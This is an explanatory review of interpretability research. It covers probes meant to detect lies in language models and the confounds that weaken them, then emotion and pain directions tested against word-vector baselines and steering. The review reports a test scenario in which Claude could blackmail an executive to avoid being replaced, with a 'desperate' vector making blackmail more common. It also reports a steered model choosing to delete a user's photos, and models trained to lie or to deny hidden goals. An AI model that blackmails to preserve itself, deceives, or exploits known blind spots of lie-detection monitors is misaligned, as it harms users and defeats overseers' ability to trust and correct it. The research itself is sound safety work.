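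Some papers use control-adjusted scores to make probes easier to compare. Natarajan and colleagues subtract a probe's median score on Alpaca from all of its scores, so that zero corresponds to typical chat. This removes differences in the probes' baselines, but it cannot change Cohen's d or AUROC because it subtracts the same number from lies and controls. About half of everyday chat has a positive adjusted score, so a positive score is not a sign of deception. In the example above, lies have an average adjusted score of 4, but the average would be 1 if the researcher subtracted the median for near misses instead of chat.

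### Intent or prompt?

Natarajan and colleagues studied which choices make an instruction-pair probe work well. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the prompt pairs, sets of facts, layers and rules for selecting tokens, then tested them on three sets of honest and deceptive responses. The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the token-selection rule. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts explained 71.0%.

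They conclude that the probes capture an intent to deceive rather than the content of what the model says. They argue that replacing a prompt about white lies with one about forgery changes the intent, while replacing facts about whales with facts about history changes only the content.

The variance figures would fit equally well if the probe detected something about the prompt other than an intention to deceive. The two halves of a training pair contain the same reply and differ only in the prompt, so the classifier can learn only the effects of the prompt. It may have learned to detect an intention to deceive, but it could instead have learned to detect the tone of the instruction or the presence of a word like "dishonest". In either case, new prompts would change the probe's performance, just as new framings changed the results of probes for test awareness. The facts would matter little,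 because the same facts appear with both prompts.

A better argument for intent comes from probes aimed at particular kinds of deception. Natarajan and colleagues wrote prompts for 16 kinds, such as evasion and forgery, and generated a separate test set for each. The matching probe was among the best three on 8 of the 16 test sets, compared with about 3 expected by chance. But they generated the test responses by prompting a model to use or avoid that kind of deception, so the probe might be detecting the effects of similar instructions.

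One example from Natarajan and colleagues favors the prompt reading. The model is prompted to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, and a customer asks about the 737 MAX. The probe with the default prompts flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. They suggest that this probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. On the known-facts questions from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, the probe's AUROC was 0.374, so honest answers tended to score as more deceptive than lies.

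#### Keeping the prompt fixed

The two readings predict different results when the prompt stays the same and only the answer changes. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* with 15 characters who hold false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. For each factual question, they collected a true answer from the model as a helpful assistant and a false one from the model in character. They first scored each answer after the prompt that produced it, then scored both answers after the character's prompt.

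They also ran a test in which the wrong answer follows an instruction and the right answer breaks it. For example, when asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model answers either "[11]" or "(13)". The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for separating true answers from false ones.

| Probe | Different prompts | Same prompt | Right answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
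| Role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The probe's success depended mostly on the difference between the prompts. It scored 0.862 when the prompts differed and 0.438 when they were the same. The lower score alone could fit a probe for intent, since a flat-earther who denies that the Earth is round is arguably not trying to deceive anyone. Such a probe should give similar scores to both answers, which would put the result near 0.5. But by the same reasoning, it should also have scored near 0.5 when the prompts differed.

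The result of 0.170 is also hard to explain by intent to deceive, because using the wrong brackets deceives nobody. The result suggests that the probe partly tracks disobedience. That would also lower the probe's AUROC when both answers come after the character's prompt, since the true answer is then out of character. The role-play probe's 0.819 shows that it retains a fair amount of information about truth when the prompt is fixed.

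The probe by von Klinski and colleagues is also linear, but its training data include questions where the prompt demands a wrong answer, so obedience no longer predicts truth. Its perfect score on the bracket test is unsurprising because they designed the data to remove that confound. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is a more independent success. Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, an earlier probe by Cooney and colleagues scored almost perfectly on the bracket test and two similar tests, but only 0.171 on characters with the prompt fixed.

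### Perfect aliasing

Researchers often train truth probes on cases where the model answers honestly. If the true answer and the model's answer always match in these cases, no probe trained on them can show which of the two it reads. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and studies it in a simple game.

The system prompt contains a secret bit, such as "The access flag is currently set to 1." A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change from trial to trial, so a probe cannot succeed by predicting a particular letter.

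With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are both 1 or both 0. Training a probe to predict the truth from these trials therefore uses exactly the same inputs and labels as training it to predict the prescribed answer, and produces the same probe. With a rival, the two labels are opposites. Take any two rival trials, one with a true bit of 1 and one with a true bit of 0. If the first has the higher score, the pair counts toward the AUROC for truth. If the second does, it counts toward the AUROC for the prescribed answer. A tie adds half to each, so

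AUROC for truth + AUROC for prescribed answer = 1

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards for playing the game well, until it lied to rivals every time. Over three training runs, a probe trained only on ally trials averaged an AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or no longer represented it. By the formula, the ally-only probe detects the prescribed answer almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.994.

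When two labels are aliased in the training data, a probe could track either one. After similar training, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B gave rivals the same answer regardless of the true bit. Probes trained on ally trials still predicted the true bit on rival trials, with AUROCs of 0.815 for Llama and 0.969 for Mistral.

Retraining a probe for each condition can also mislead. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 14 variants of a prompt telling it to deceive rivals. Probes retrained on each variant's ally trials had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, while a single probe, trained once on another variant and then frozen, scored 0.875 to 1.000. The retrained probes' low scores could be mistaken for evidence that some prompts had hidden the truth. On one variant, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on rival trials the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986.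 Good accuracy on honest cases did not show which probe would track the truth when the model lied.

Jayabahu recommends that researchers:

- train truth probes on both honest and deceptive cases, if they have labeled examples of deception;
- apply one frozen probe across all conditions and report it next to any retrained ones;
- vary the output symbols independently of their meaning;
- report how often the model lies separately for each true answer, which would reveal a model that always says the same thing;
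- choose token positions that correspond across models' chat formats, and report the uncertainty of every score.

The experiment does not show how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels. The probe trained on both roles also had about twice as many examples, including labeled lies, which a developer monitoring a new model may not have. Because the prompt states the bit, the probe may read the bit copied from the prompt instead of anything the model worked out. In another version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two queues. A probe trained on both roles performed at chance through layer 16 of Gemma and then rose to 1.000. This counts against simple copying, but none of the models lied reliably in that version.

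Instruction-pair probes have a milder form of the problem. Their label is the instruction, which may or may not match what the model does. With equal numbers of honest and dishonest instructions, Jayabahu shows that the instruction label agrees with the label "the model lied" at a rate of

½ × [(1 − lying rate under the honest instruction) + lying rate under the dishonest instruction]

With lying rates of 5% and 90%, the labels agree 92.5% of the time, so a probe that detected only the instruction would appear to be very good at detecting lies.

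### Varying the lie independently of its setting

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts chosen to break many of these links. The probes are meant to detect statements that the model should know are false, not intent. In many transcripts, the model answers a question truthfully or falsely, and the user then asks whether the answer was accurate. The model's reply can also be true or false, and all four combinations appear, so an earlier false answer does not reveal whether the last reply is false. The dataset has equal numbers of true and false cases, and it controls for length and number of messages.

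The next test used two fine-tuned models that both deny having a particular hidden goal. Only one of them has the goal, so only its denials are lies. The most flexible probe, a small network that reads several layers and many tokens, separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials. The transcripts have the same structure, so neither the prompt nor the wording can explain the result.

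The two models have different weights, though, so the probe might be responding to some other difference between them. A further test compared a model's true hidden goal with goals it did not have, and the AUROC reached 0.997. This comparison stays within one model, but the wording varies. Swapping the goals between two models and scoring every denial in both would control for both the model and the wording.

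## Emotion, pain and place decoded from word associations alone

Text about grief mentions funerals, hospitals and empty chairs, so a probe for grief could succeed by responding to words that tend to occur near "grief". Banning the word itself doesn't remove this confound, and neither does matching the texts with other unhappy texts, because descriptions of different situations use different words. In 2026, researchers reported directions for 171 emotions in one model and for pain in 25 others. A critic then reproduced a large part of the results by running similar analyses on word vectors, without a language model.

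### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for directions that represent emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They built one such "emotion vector" for each of 171 words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate":

1. Claude wrote 1,200 short stories per emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics, about a character who feels it. The prompt forbade the emotion word and its direct synonyms.
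2. The researchers averaged the model's activations over each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
3. They averaged the results for one emotion and subtracted the average over all the emotions.
4. They recorded activations on emotionally neutral text and found the directions along which these varied most. They then removed enough of these directions from each vector to account for half of the neutral variance.

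The third step uses stories about other emotions as controls, so a vector cannot just detect stories or characters with feelings. The fourth step removes variation unrelated to emotion, which can be large. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026) applied the same step to emotion directions in two small Qwen models. Averaged over all layers, the AUROC for recognizing an emotion in new Reddit comments rose from 0.62 to 0.88 in one model and from 0.61 to 0.89 in the other. At the layers they went on to use, a single direction accounted for over 99% of the neutral variance.

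Each of Claude's emotion vectors scores highest on documents that express its emotion, and similar emotions have similar vectors. The main axis along which the vectors differ correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. Sofroniew and colleagues do not find this surprising, and they expect a simple model of word meanings to show a similar structure. They use other tests to argue that the vectors capture more than word meanings.

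### Changing only the dose

The study's best-matched control is a pair of prompts that differ only in a number. In both, a user cheerfully reports feeling great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, says that all the pain is gone, and asks for help getting more. The dose is a safe 1,000 mg in one prompt and a life-threatening 8,000 mg in the other.

At the digit that differs, the "terrified" vector shows no clear difference in early layers. In later layers it is more active for 8,000 mg, and the gap is pronounced at the last token before Claude's reply. The researchers show this in a chart but give no effect size. Ruling out a response to large numbers in general also requires templates in which the larger number is harmless or reassuring.

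In a second experiment, a user says their marriage has been either "hard" or "good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in the same words either way. In late layers, the "happy" vector stays more active on those words when the user has said "good."

Both results show that the model combines words with their context, but not how much the vectors' success on ordinary text depends on this.

### Static word vectors as a floor

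A static word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word the same way in every context, so "cold" has the same vector in "a cold drink" and "a cold stare". An algorithm calculates the vectors once from a large body of text, giving similar vectors to words that appear near similar words. A researcher can represent a sentence by averaging the vectors of its words, but this discards word order, so "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" have the same average.

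*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) reran four published analyses with such averages in place of a language model's activations. It used three standard sets of static vectors, GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, with 300 numbers per word. Unlike the random networks described earlier, which have learned nothing, these vectors contain learned word associations, but they are used without a network. Their performance is a baseline that requires no processing of context. Beating it does not prove that a model has more than word associations, because a richer record of those associations could also do better.

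Barenholtz did not try the baseline on the dose template, and argues that averaged vectors cannot test it. The reason is visible in the arithmetic. In a sentence of n words, replacing "1000" with "8000" changes the sentence's score on any direction by

(score of "8000" − score of "1000") / n

whatever the other words are. The change is the same for milligrams of Tylenol as for steps walked, if the sentences are equally long. An average therefore cannot make a number frightening only when it is a dose. Barenholtz names these templates, along with steering, as the most likely places to find evidence about the model itself.

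### Place and year of death

Two of the four cases come from Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024). They trained linear probes on Llama 2 models to predict the coordinates of places and the death years of historical figures from their names. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions explain. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for predictions worse than that.

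The table shows R² on about 7,000 new places and 7,000 new figures.

| Source of the vectors | Coordinates | Year of death |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| fastText | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.91 | 0.84 |

Word vectors can do this because the words associated with a name partly reflect where and when people use it. Names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of western places are closer to the names of American universities.

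The language models do much better because they process the name. When Barenholtz averaged Llama's input vectors over a name's tokens, before any processing, R² was only 0.52 to 0.60.

#### Is the advantage only coarse sorting?

Barenholtz argues that Llama 2 7B's advantage over GloVe comes mostly from sorting items into the right country or century. Assigning each place the average coordinates of its true country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Within countries, Llama's predictions correlate at only 0.35 with latitude and 0.23 with longitude, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. Within centuries, Llama's predictions correlate at 0.12 with the year of death.

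For the historical figures, any large gain in R² almost certainly comes from placing people nearer the right century, because differences between centuries account for 99.6% of the variation in death years. The gain is still real, since the median error fell from 175 years with GloVe to 95 with Llama, over a range of nearly 2,800 years.

For places, the low correlations understate what the activations contain. Barenholtz removed everything that a place's country could predict from Llama's activations and trained a new probe on the rest. Its correlations within countries were 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, well above those of the original probe. The original probe was trained to minimize error over the whole world, and using small differences within a country would have reduced that error very little. Also removing what the word vectors could predict lowered the correlations only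 to 0.46 and 0.39. Most of the order within countries therefore can't be predicted from these word vectors, at least not linearly.

Part of the gap between word vectors and language models comes from ambiguous names. The average of the word vectors in "John Smith" is the same for everyone with that name. Barenholtz therefore also tried static vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, each about one place or person. On the items that have such a vector, R² rose to 0.79 for coordinates and 0.80 for year of death. Pythia 2.8B scored 0.77 for latitude, 0.81 for longitude and 0.74 for year of death, and Llama 2 7B scored 0.89, 0.90 and 0.82. The article vectors have an unfair advantage because each is already matched to the correct place or person, and because the datasets also come from Wikipedia.

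Pythia and the article vectors have equal R², but Pythia's median error is 1,192 km, compared with 2,448 km for the article vectors. R² depends on squared errors, so a few predictions on the wrong continent lower it a lot. Pythia seems to be closer on most places but further off on some.

A harder test is to predict the coordinates of places on a continent left out of the probe's training data. Every representation did worse on this test than guessing the average. Extrapolation is part of the reason, since a probe trained without the Americas has few examples of longitudes like theirs. But Europe shares its latitudes with parts of Asia and North America, and Llama's median error there was still 34 degrees. When Barenholtz held out whole periods of history instead, Llama's R² was 0.19 and the word vectors' R² values were below zero, so Llama may contain some information about historical order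 that the word vectors lack.

### Pain and its matched controls

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) searched for a direction that represents pain in 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They wanted to separate pain from everything that usually comes with it, so they wrote 200 sentences, 20 in each of ten categories.

| Pain | Controls |
|---|---|
| Physical | Fear: a threat without harm |
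| Psychological, such as grief | Negative emotion, mostly anger and disgust |
| Social, such as humiliation | Negative world state: things going badly |
| Moral injury: acting against one's values under pressure | Bodily sensation without pain, such as a weighted blanket |
| Cognitive, such as repeated failure | Neutral statements |

A typical pain sentence is "The knife slices into my finger", and a typical fear sentence is "The footsteps behind me get closer". Each ends with "I feel:", and the researchers read the activations there. The pain direction is the average activation for the pain sentences minus the average for the controls, after a cleaning step like the one for emotion vectors. On held-out sentences, its AUROC ranged from 0.91 to 1.00 across the models, with a median of 0.98. On a second set, written from a template in which only one or two key words change, it ranged from 0.85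 to 0.94.

With static word vectors, Barenholtz got AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.88 on the first set and 0.77 to 0.80 on the second. In an earlier independent review, classifiers that use surface features such as keywords reached at most 0.73 and 0.67, and the reviewers concluded that wording did not explain the models' success. But a list of pain words would miss "knife", while the word's vector reflects that it often occurs near words for injuries. The matched controls don't remove such clues, because a fear sentence can be unpleasant like a pain sentence but mention footsteps instead of a knife.

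The models still clearly outperform the word vectors. If the scores were normal with equal spreads, the word vectors' AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.88 would correspond to a Cohen's d of about 1.5 to 1.7, and the models' median of 0.98 to a d of about 2.9. The difference looks smaller in AUROC because AUROC cannot exceed 1. On an extra control set of intense positive experiences, the word vectors reached only 0.66 to 0.71, so their direction partly tracks intensity. The models' directions separated pain from these experiences in every case.

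#### How the controls shape the direction

The claim that the direction represents pain, and not distress in general, was first based on the direction's low cosine similarity to those for fear (0.12) and negative emotion (0.21). But the pain direction is computed by subtracting an average that includes the fear and negative-emotion sentences, which lowers both similarities.

Suppose each sentence has two scores, one for unpleasantness and one for hurt. Neutral sentences score (0, 0), fear sentences (4, 0) and pain sentences (4, 3). The directions from neutral to pain and from neutral to fear have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Suppose also that three of the five control categories score (4, 0) and the other two (0, 0), averaging (2.4, 0). The directions from that average are (1.6, 3) for pain and (1.6, 0) for fear, and their similarity drops to 0.47, although the pain and fear sentences are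 the same.

Tagliabue and colleagues report this effect themselves. When they measured every direction from neutral sentences, pain's similarity rose to 0.58 with fear and 0.77 with negative emotion. Static word vectors show the same pattern, as pain's similarity to fear is about 0 with the original construction and 0.54 to 0.61 with a neutral baseline. The low similarity is therefore weak evidence that the models treat pain as distinct. Pain does overlap more with sadness in the models (0.38) than in the word vectors (0.10 to 0.19).

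### What a ban on emotion words leaves in

Anthropic did not release its emotion stories, so Barenholtz used stories from an independent replication that followed the same prompt. The replication covered 12 emotions and generated its stories with Qwen2.5 7B instead of Claude. It discarded 493 of 1,300 texts, almost all because they named an emotion despite instructions not to, and kept 709 stories.

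For stories on new topics, word vectors separated each emotion from the other 11 with an average AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. They identified the right emotion out of 12 for 41% to 51% of the stories, compared with 11% for always choosing the most common emotion. Even directions built only from the vectors for the 12 emotion words had an average AUROC of 0.75 to 0.80.

The ban doesn't remove the words that usually surround the banned word. One of Anthropic's examples for "desperate" describes a man who faces arrest, has no job and has lost his wife. It never uses the word, but much of its vocabulary is common in text about desperation.

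Barenholtz also tested Reddit comments, in case the replication's stories were unusually formulaic. Across 27 emotions, the average AUROC was 0.79 to 0.82, and it fell by about 0.01 after he removed every comment containing an emotion word or a synonym.

This case is the least complete of the four because it doesn't include a language model's score on the same stories. It shows that word associations are enough to recognize emotions fairly well under the ban, but not how much Claude adds to them.

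### Where the pain direction goes beyond word associations

In the October 2026 version of their paper, Tagliabue and colleagues responded to the baseline by building pain directions from four sets of word vectors, and they confirmed the AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.88. They then tried these directions on 420 short conversations in which a user mistreats the model, describes their own suffering, or chats about something neutral.

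Scores are in standard deviations from each model's average. In the language models, conversations with mistreatment averaged +0.43, those with a suffering user −0.60, and neutral ones −0.35. Mistreatment scored higher than the user's suffering in all 25 models, by 1.03 on average. For the word vectors, this gap was between −0.44 and +0.30.

The models' direction is therefore more than an average of word associations, but pain may not explain the gap. Of the 21 kinds of conversation, those with users in physical pain scored lowest, at −1.43, below casual chat. Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that the direction represents a speaker's own pain rather than pain observed in others. But the mistreatment conversations involve insults, pressure and rejection, while the suffering conversations involve grief, illness and abuse, so they differ in content as well as in who is hurt.

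In further controls, kind messages to the model, such as praise, scored −0.03, which is 0.32 above neutral conversations. Mistreatment scored 0.78 above neutral, so up to about 40% of that rise may come from any talk about the listener. When users aimed the same insults at themselves ("I'm an idiot"), the score rose only about half as far above neutral. This is good evidence that the direction depends on the target as well as the words.

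The target does not have to be the model, however. Tagliabue and colleagues also swapped the roles, so that the assistant said every line and the user was about to reply, and the gap was still 0.98. The gap also remained when they told the model it was a talking teapot. A direction for hostility toward whoever speaks next would fit these results about as well as a direction for the model's own pain. They acknowledge that their tests do not show whose state the direction represents.

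### Steering results outside the baseline

Static word vectors produce no behavior, so they can't serve as a baseline for steering experiments. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between pairs of activities and gave each activity an Elo score, a rating that rises each time the activity is chosen. Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude read about an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering had a correlation of 0.85 with how well the vector had predicted Claude's preferences beforehand. General disruption would not produce such an orderly pattern. In a test scenario where Claude could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, adding the "desperate" vector made blackmail more common, and adding "calm" made it less common.

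Tagliabue and colleagues steered a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5 32B while it chose between two buttons. The table shows how often it chose to delete the user's photos.

| Alternative | No steering | Random direction | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A button that does nothing | 0% | 13% | 59% | 75% |
| Turning on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 10% | 83% |

The alternative matters because, as the second row shows, pain looks only somewhat stronger than sadness when the alternative is a button that does nothing. The researchers also compared pain with 100 random directions on four such choices, and at most five matched it on any one choice.

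The effect is unusually strong, but it does not look like a response to pain. If it were, steering should make the model more likely to press a free button that promised relief, but it lowered the rate from 86% to 56%. When asked which button was better and which was worse, the steered model named the harmful button for both on 52% of prompts.

Steering also cannot rule out that a direction encodes only word associations. A direction that encoded only the vocabulary of desperate situations might push a model toward blackmail too, because people in passages with that vocabulary often do desperate things.

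### Fairer controls for emotion and sentiment

A fairer control can shrink an effect without removing it, as Khan and colleagues found when they tested whether models use emotion directions to judge sentiment. A probe given only the scores on eight emotion directions told positive tweets from negative ones with 88.7% accuracy in the smaller Qwen model and 90.7% in the larger. To test whether the models themselves use this information, the researchers removed the eight directions from the activations. The models' own accuracy fell by 9.3 and 9.7 percentage points, compared with 0.8 and 0.5 when the researchers removed eight random directions instead.

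But this comparison is unfair, because activations vary much more along the emotion directions than along random ones. Removing the emotion directions removed 4.7% and 8.1% of the activations' energy (their squared length), compared with 0.8% and 0.35% for random directions. Khan and colleagues therefore removed only enough of the emotion component to match the energy lost in the random removal. The accuracy loss was then 2.4 and 1.1 points larger than with random directions. On sentences from film reviews, the extra losses were about 0.6 points, and none was significant after correction for multiple tests.

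Energy grows with the square of the share removed, so matching it meant removing only about 40% of the emotion component in the smaller model and 20% in the larger. The matched figures therefore do not measure how much the models rely on these directions in total. The remaining effect may also have little to do with emotions in particular. The space spanned by the emotion directions contains 41% to 67% of the direction that separates positive from negative text, while a random space of the same size contains about 1% or less. Khan and colleagues conclude that their results do not establish "a uniquely emotional mechanism". A stricter control would remove directions for something else that varies a lot in the data, such as topic.

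Positive and negative texts also tend to describe different events. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) removed this confound in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* by having GPT-4o write positive and negative versions of the same 221 events. In one event, a restaurant changes the time of a reservation and tells its guests either clearly or confusingly. With four tones and four audiences for each version, this made 3,536 texts.

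In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the average difference between positive and negative versions of an event pointed in almost the same direction for new events as for old ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.98. Yet removing that direction from individual pairs left 83% to 91% of the length of their difference. Averaging over many pairs cancels out whatever varies between them, so the average can be highly reproducible even though the shared direction accounts for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of a typical difference. Some of the rest depends on tone and audience. The two versions of an event still use different words, such as "unnecessary delays" in a negative one, so static word vectors might also be able to tell them apart.

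### Emotion labels on features for scenery

Labels for sparse autoencoder features can have the same problem. Presa and de Oliveira (2026), in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, found features in Llama 3.1 8B that responded most strongly to scenes of boredom, excitement and confusion, and at first treated them as features for these emotions. They then checked which words each feature made the model more likely to write. The "boredom" feature promoted "waiting" and "patience", the "excitement" feature promoted "festival", "concert" and "camping", and the "confusion" feature promoted "street", "city" and "sidewalk". The features apparently responded to the settings of the scenes.

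A list of promoted words is not conclusive either. One feature promoted vague words such as "atmospheric" and "feeling". Yet when Presa and de Oliveira steered with it, a panel of five language models identified awe in all three outputs. A random control showed a weakness in the panel's labels. Steering with a randomly chosen feature produced incoherent text, but the panel still labeled six of the seven outputs "confusion".

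Tagliabue and colleagues also looked for pain among already labeled features before they built their own direction. Of seven features labeled "pain" or "pain and discomfort", only one responded to their pain sentences, and only in one or two of 15 comparisons. None responded when the researchers put "I am a human in pain" in front of the sentences.
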